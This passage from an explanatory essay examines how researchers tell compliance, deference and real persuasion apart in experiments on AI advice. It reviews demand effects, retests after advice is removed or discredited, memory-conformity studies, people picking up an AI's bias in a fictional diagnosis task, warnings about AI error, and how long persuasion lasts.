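Everyone in the quiz could win a prize, so we can't tell how many people would have followed the LLM without one. To find out, researchers have to pay some participants and not others. Marcoccia and colleagues did this with film trivia and found that payment improved accuracy somewhat but left people nearly as confident. If payment makes no difference, perhaps nobody was complying, or the payment was too small to matter. If it does make a difference, people may have stopped complying, or they may have thought harder and come to believe something else.

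Paying people for correct answers also can't show how firmly they believe the answers they give. A quiz taker may have no idea whether a civilisation had a written language. Like Tariq, she would still be making a sensible bet by giving the LLM's answer if she thought it even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

One of Asch's students gave a wrong answer partly to improve the experimenter's data. Psychologists call cues that suggest a study's hypothesis "demand characteristics", a term that *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces to Martin Orne in 1962. The same paper describes a framework in which these cues affect results only if participants are aware of the hypothesis, want to help confirm it, and know how to respond in a way that does.

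In many studies, a participant who has guessed the hypothesis still has to work out which answers would support it. This is very easy in experiments on AI advice, because she sees the AI's answer and then answers the same question again. If she thinks the researchers want to see people follow the AI, she knows which answer to choose.

Even so, participants may not be very eager to help researchers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a 2019 report by Mummolo and Peterson, who found in tests with more than 12,000 participants that telling people the hypothesis didn't change the effects being measured. This makes the wish to help less of a concern, although their experiments didn't involve AI advice, where helping takes only one click.

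Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues checked for this problem in some detail in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. The AI always advised one group, but twice showed the other "No advice available". The researchers had told the second group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to be useful, which might have sounded like a hint to take the advice seriously.

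Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Participants who considered themselves financially expert accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes held back its advice and 38% of the time if it hadn't. The researchers think that holding back spared these participants the tiring work of comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. But they may have accepted the advice because the flattering description of the AI made them think they were supposed to.

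Wolczynski and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, participants read the description at the start, so it should have worked at once. But experts in the two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often (61% and 57%) before it first held back. Second, everyone in the second group read the description, yet those who didn't consider themselves expert accepted advice slightly less often than those in the first group (68% against 73%). Third, the description didn't make people more accurate or more confident, either in their own first answers or in the AI.

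The comparison of early decisions is weaker than it sounds, because it used only the experts' wrong first answers. Based on the published figures, the description could have multiplied the experts' odds of accepting advice by anything from about 0.4 to 3.8. After the AI had held back, the odds differed between the groups by a factor of 2.9, and the early data can't rule out an effect of that size. The results for the other participants are more persuasive, because a general wish to please should have raised acceptance among them too, and there is no sign that it did.

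The researchers concede that they can't rule out a demand effect that appears only in experts and only after the AI has withheld advice. They argue that such an effect would no longer be a rival explanation, because it would arise from the experience of using such an AI. That seems too quick, because an expert might notice the missing advice, guess that it was the point of the study, and follow the next recommendation to help the researchers. Her behaviour would depend on the experience, as they say, but she would be complying with them and wouldn't necessarily follow recommendations from her own bank's software.

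All three checks also concern the difference between the groups, so they can't show why people accepted so much advice. Those who didn't consider themselves experts took it about 70% of the time in both groups. Every question had two good answers, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. Agreeing was therefore often harmless, so people had little reason to refuse. If everyone was equally keen to please, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

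Researchers can reduce the problem in simple ways. Sowden and colleagues used a cover story about speaking and typing to hide their interest in conformity, then questioned participants afterwards and excluded the one who had realised the accomplices were not real participants. *Can Humans Detect AI?* describes asking people at the end what they thought the study was about. This identifies people who guessed the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether they acted on it, and those who did may be reluctant to say so.

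Researchers could also measure the effect directly by giving two random groups the same advice, but telling one that they expect people to follow the AI and the other that they expect people to stick to their own answers. If both groups switch about equally often, a wish to please the researchers can't explain much of the switching. A large difference would give a rough idea of how far an unspoken hint could have moved people in an ordinary experiment.

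## What remains when the advice is taken away

Researchers can also ask the question again later, without the AI. If Ilse said New York only to avoid contradicting the AI, she no longer has a reason to say it. Marta and Owen came to believe that the answer is New York, so they should give it again.

A researcher can run such a retest in two ways, which are easy to confuse. She can take the advice off the screen without comment, or she can tell participants that it was worthless, for example because a computer picked it at random. Both methods remove the prompt to agree with the advice, but the second also removes the reason to believe it.

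### What persuasion and compliance predict

| | Answer after the advice is removed | Answer after the advice is discredited |
|---|---|---|
| Marta (convinced by the argument) | New York | New York |
| Owen (deferred to the assistant) | New York | Rome |
| Ilse (complied) | Rome | Rome |

If the researcher only switches the assistant off, Owen still remembers that a source with a good record said New York, so he has as much reason to believe it as before. Suppose he then learns that the assistant picks one of the four cities at random. A random pick is right 25% of the time, so the formula that gave Owen his 75% now puts the odds of New York against Rome at 25 to 75, or one to three, the same as when he gave New York 20% and Rome 60%. He should go back to Rome, even though he had sincerely believed the answer was New York.

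A researcher can therefore identify Ilse by retesting after removing the advice, and Marta by retesting after discrediting it. Telling all three apart requires both retests, in that order.

Real participants won't fit these patterns so neatly. Marta may waver if she took the assistant's word for how cold New York gets. Ilse may repeat New York because the researcher still has her earlier answer and she doesn't want to look fickle. Owen may not go back to Rome. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false, which they call the continued influence effect. Owen might have forgotten where he got the idea, or thought of his own reasons in the meantime. So if someone keeps a wrong answer after the advice is discredited, that doesn't prove they were convinced by reasons.

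The timing of the discrediting also matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. Someone who distrusts an adviser from the start may never weigh its arguments. Marta might therefore not have been convinced if she had known about the bias beforehand, but if she hears about it afterwards, she has already weighed the arguments.

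Discrediting a source is different from correcting its answers. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each conversation, the participants followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. People evidently withdraw their trust from an AI that keeps misleading them. But retesting them on the earlier questions would not have shown whether the AI had persuaded them, because they had already seen the right answers.

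### False memories of a film

The best-known retest after discrediting is in *Following the Crowd* (Edelson, Sharot, Dolan and Dudai, 2011). According to the Weizmann Institute's *Thanks for the Memories* (2011), volunteers watched a documentary in small groups and returned individually three days later to answer questions about it and rate their confidence. On a later visit, they retook the test in a brain scanner, where they saw the answers others in their group had supposedly given, next to photographs of those people. The researchers had planted false answers to some questions that the volunteer had answered correctly and confidently on the first test.

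Volunteers gave the false answer nearly 70% of the time. The researchers then invited them back again, told them a computer had generated the planted answers at random, and repeated the test. Close to half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and the rest reverted to the original, correct ones. So roughly a third of the planted answers led to lasting errors.

Researchers who use this design usually call the lasting errors private conformity and the temporary ones public conformity, which is roughly the same as compliance. The first label is reasonable, but the second assumes that anyone who reverted had never believed the group.

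Suppose a volunteer is 70% sure that a dress in the film was red, and she thinks each of four other viewers has an independent 70% chance of remembering its colour correctly. If all four say blue, she should be about 93% sure that it was blue. When she learns that the four answers were random, she should go back to being 70% sure that it was red. The researchers would record a temporary error and call it public conformity, even though she believed each answer when she gave it and had good reason to change back.

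The temporary errors therefore mix compliance with deference, and the experiment can't show how much of each there was. Their number is an upper limit on compliance, provided that nobody who complied repeated the wrong answer to stay consistent. A retest before the announcement would have helped separate the two, because volunteers who had deferred would still have given the group's answer.

In the brain scans, the hippocampus and amygdala were more strongly active together when people saw the group's false answers if the error was going to last. The hippocampus is important for long-term memory, and the amygdala plays a part in emotion and social life. This difference appeared before the final test, so the lasting errors probably weren't just a refusal to back down at the end. But the scans can't show whether the volunteers who later reverted had believed the group.

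### Other people's memories and a computer's

Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues (2018), in *Social Conformity in Autism*, adapted the design and added a computer source. They tested 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. Participants watched a series of words on a screen in groups of five, which included actors. Then, in separate cubicles, they judged whether each of 240 words was old (from the series) or new. On a second test half an hour later, they saw the answers of the four others in their group or of four computer programs before giving their own. The researchers said the programs were about as accurate as the average person. For 80 words that a participant had got right with middling confidence, all four answers were wrong. For another 20, the participant saw only a row of Xs instead of answers, so that the researchers could measure ordinary forgetting.

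After a 45-minute break, the researchers told participants that all the answers had been random and gave them a third test. The results for the non-autistic participants follow.

| Share of trials | Four people's answers | Xs in the same block | Four computers' answers | Xs in the same block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the second test | 58.9% | 23.6% | 44.7% | 23.6% |
| Wrong on the second test, right on the third | 31.8% | 11.3% | 25.5% | 10.0% |
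| Wrong on both tests | 27.0% | 12.3% | 19.2% | 13.6% |

People who forget a word once tend to forget it again, even without anyone's influence. Dividing 27.0 by 58.9 gives 46% for other people, and the same calculation gives 43% for the computers. But it also gives 52% and 58% for the trials with Xs, where nobody had influenced anyone, so the 46% and 43% can't be read as the share of errors caused by other people or computers that lasted.

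A better estimate subtracts the forgetting baseline, which leaves 14.7 points of lasting error after human influence and 5.6 after computer influence. The human effect is statistically clear, but the computer effect falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.055) and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11 points. Among the autistic participants, the computer effect was only three points.

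Even these figures are probably too high. People who had only complied with the group, and went back to their own memory on the third test, would still make ordinary memory mistakes. Some of these would fall on words where they had earlier gone along with the group, and so would count as lasting errors. On a trial with Xs, the same mistake would follow a correct second answer and wouldn't count. If ordinary mistakes were as common on the third test as on the second, this difference in counting would account for about five more points of the human figure and three of the computer figure, leaving nine or ten points of lasting influence from people and about three from computers. Researchers could avoid the problem by counting every wrong answer on the third test, whatever the person said on the second.

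Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that human answers influenced participants more than computer answers did only for lasting errors, which would be surprising if participants had followed human answers mainly to fit in. However, the raw gap between human and computer influence was nearly the same size for lasting errors (7.8 points) and temporary ones (6.3 points), although only the first gap was significant. The human advantage may not be general. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* reports an image memory experiment in which people conformed to AI and human partners about equally.

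It is unclear whether the lasting errors, called "private conformity", mean that participants came to believe the wrong answers. Nobody gave them an argument, so they can't have been convinced by reasons. If they had deferred to the answers they saw, they should have stopped once they knew those answers were random. Some may have come to remember the word differently. Others may have been left unsure and guessed, and a guess on a two-option question is wrong half the time. Non-autistic participants' confidence on the third test is consistent with guessing. It averaged 53 out of 100 both when they kept the wrong answer and when they returned to the right one.

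### Repeating an AI's mistakes without the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed an AI without discrediting it. Their participants played doctors looking for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. Each tissue sample was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and negative if it had more light cells. The other half used the reverse rule, but the logic is the same, so this section describes only the dark version.

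While participants classified samples, an AI labelled each one positive or negative. Its only mistakes were on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always labelled positive although they were negative under the rule. These samples weren't very hard, and people working alone got about 6% of them wrong.

The first of the three experiments tested only whether people follow such an AI while it is on. Among 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the other two experiments, participants then classified more samples without the AI.

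| Errors on the critical samples | With the AI | After the AI had gone | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (199 people) | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Experiment 3 (197 people) | 37% | 33% | 7% |

In Experiment 2, a little under half of the AI's effect on errors remained after the AI was removed, and in Experiment 3, almost all of it did. The later phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI called more of these positive than people who hadn't (2.9 against 2.2 in Experiment 2, and 3.7 against 2.7 in Experiment 3).

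These participants weren't just going along with the AI, because it was off and had never given advice on the evenly balanced samples. They might still have been trying to give the diagnosis the researchers seemed to want. But to do that, they would have had to work out the AI's pattern of mistakes and extend it to new cases, which is a lot of effort for a task that only required a click.

### A belief or a habit?

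Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors people kept making without the AI. People may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was doing the work, and needed time to take over again. Or they may have learned a new standard from the AI's labels. The researchers lean toward learning, because in Experiment 3 the errors didn't clearly decline after the AI was turned off, and because people applied the AI's bias to the evenly balanced samples.

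Their results for the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light, are stronger evidence of learning. These samples should be about as hard to judge as those with the proportions reversed, so a careless person should get both kinds wrong about as often. Yet after the AI was removed, people who had used it misclassified only 1% or 2% of the mirror-image samples. Almost all their errors were samples wrongly called positive, which is what would happen if they had lowered the share of dark cells they needed to see before giving that answer.

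Someone who has lowered her standard may hold a new belief. The disease was fictitious, so participants knew nothing about it beyond the instructions and the AI's labels. A participant could sensibly have decided that "more dark than light" was a rough rule for beginners, and that the AI's labels showed where the real boundary lay. She would then have taken her rule from the AI but applied it herself, so she would have had no reason to stop using it when the AI was turned off.

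It could also be a habit. After seeing the word "positive" above a certain kind of pattern ten times, she might choose it without having an opinion about how many dark cells the disease requires. Participants' views of the AI don't show which explanation is right. In Experiment 2, those who made more of the critical errors tended to think the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), as one would expect if they had deferred to it. In Experiment 3, the correlation was 0.06. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but they may not have known which samples those mistakes affected.

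A few extra questions could distinguish deference to the AI from habit. Researchers could ask participants to state the rule they were using, or to say which colour was more common before giving a diagnosis. A participant who sees more light cells, recalls the instructions correctly and still says positive is acting out of habit or has overruled the instructions, and she could say which. Researchers could also announce that the AI had been wrong about every sample with slightly more light cells than dark. People who had deferred to it should then correct themselves at once, while those acting out of habit would probably need some practice.

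People can also carry over something useful from advice. Schultze and colleagues found that advice improved people's first estimates on later questions. In one of their experiments, students estimated the distances between European capitals with advice from one earlier participant, from a different one each time, or from nobody. The group without advice showed how much people improve with practice alone. The researchers expected advice to give people a frame of reference, so that a figure for London to Rome would help with Paris to Madrid. Good advice helped most, and people didn't need to be told how accurate the adviser was. Someone estimating a new distance has no advice to comply with, so the improvement must reflect something she has learned. The same mechanism may well have made the people classifying tissue worse at their task.

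### Warning people first

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task in three new experiments to test whether a warning at the start would protect people from picking up the AI's mistakes. In the first, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

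| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

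Every comparison favours the warning, but the evidence that it reduced later, unaided errors is uneven. In Experiment 1, the groups didn't differ significantly after the AI advice was removed. The best evidence comes from Experiment 2, with 198 people, where warned participants made fewer errors overall and the gap was about as wide after the advice was removed as before.

Experiment 3, with 243 people, is harder to interpret. After the AI was removed, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning worked. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and the nine-point gap had a margin of error of about nine points. Warned participants also made more errors than people who had never used the AI, and that difference would have been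 significant (*p* of about 0.04) without a strict correction for making many comparisons. Warned participants probably picked up some of the AI's bias, though less than unwarned participants.

Experiment 3 hints that two groups can follow AI advice equally often and still come to believe different things. Warned and unwarned participants went along with the AI's mistakes about equally often while it was on (32% and 35%), but the warned participants repeated fewer of them on their own. Perhaps the warning led them to accept the AI's labels temporarily without adopting its standard, much as Cohen's lawyer accepts a premise she doesn't believe. Experiment 2 doesn't show this pattern. Its warned participants followed the AI less to begin with, and their errors hardly fell after it was gone.

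The warnings had no clear effect on how participants classified the evenly balanced samples in any of the experiments. In Experiment 2, for example, warned participants classified 59% of them in line with the AI's bias, compared with 66% for the others. Most participants who had used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and those who had noticed estimated its error rate fairly accurately, at about 20% in Experiment 3, when the actual rate was 17%. They knew roughly how far to trust the AI, but they couldn't tell from its error rate which of the things they had learned from it were wrong.

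Nobody told these participants, after the AI was removed, that it had mislabelled one kind of sample. The tissue experiments therefore show what influence advice has after it is removed, while the film and word experiments show what influence it has after it is discredited. No participant in either set of experiments answered under both conditions.

### Weeks and months later

An effect that lasts an hour could be a leftover habit or a wish to be consistent, but both explanations become less likely after a longer delay. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known result. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and two months later it had not recovered.

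Compliance is a poor explanation for this. Someone who lowered her rating to be polite would have had to remember roughly what she had said and still care about it two months later, which is possible because the same researchers were asking. But people who had simply taken the AI's word should also have kept their new view, since the experiment removed the AI without discrediting it. The later finding that the AI achieved much less without evidence better supports the view that its reasons convinced people.

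Other effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted people again a month after they had talked to an AI about a political issue, and found that roughly 40% of the immediate change in attitude remained. Fading, like reverting, doesn't prove that people had merely complied. They may have forgotten arguments that once convinced them, or heard good arguments for the other side during the month.

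An AI can also change what someone thinks about one claim without helping them judge the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true or false, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again on new items. The AI reduced their belief in misinformation while they used it, but their accuracy on the new items fell steadily over the four weeks. Boredom with the study might explain some of the decline, although accuracy at the start of each session didn't fall in the same way.

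The contrast with the tissue experiments may reflect how well what people learned from the AI in one case applied to the next. An AI's reasons for doubting one news story often have no bearing on another. In the tissue task, a single rule covered every sample, so people could easily apply anything they learned from the AI to the next one.
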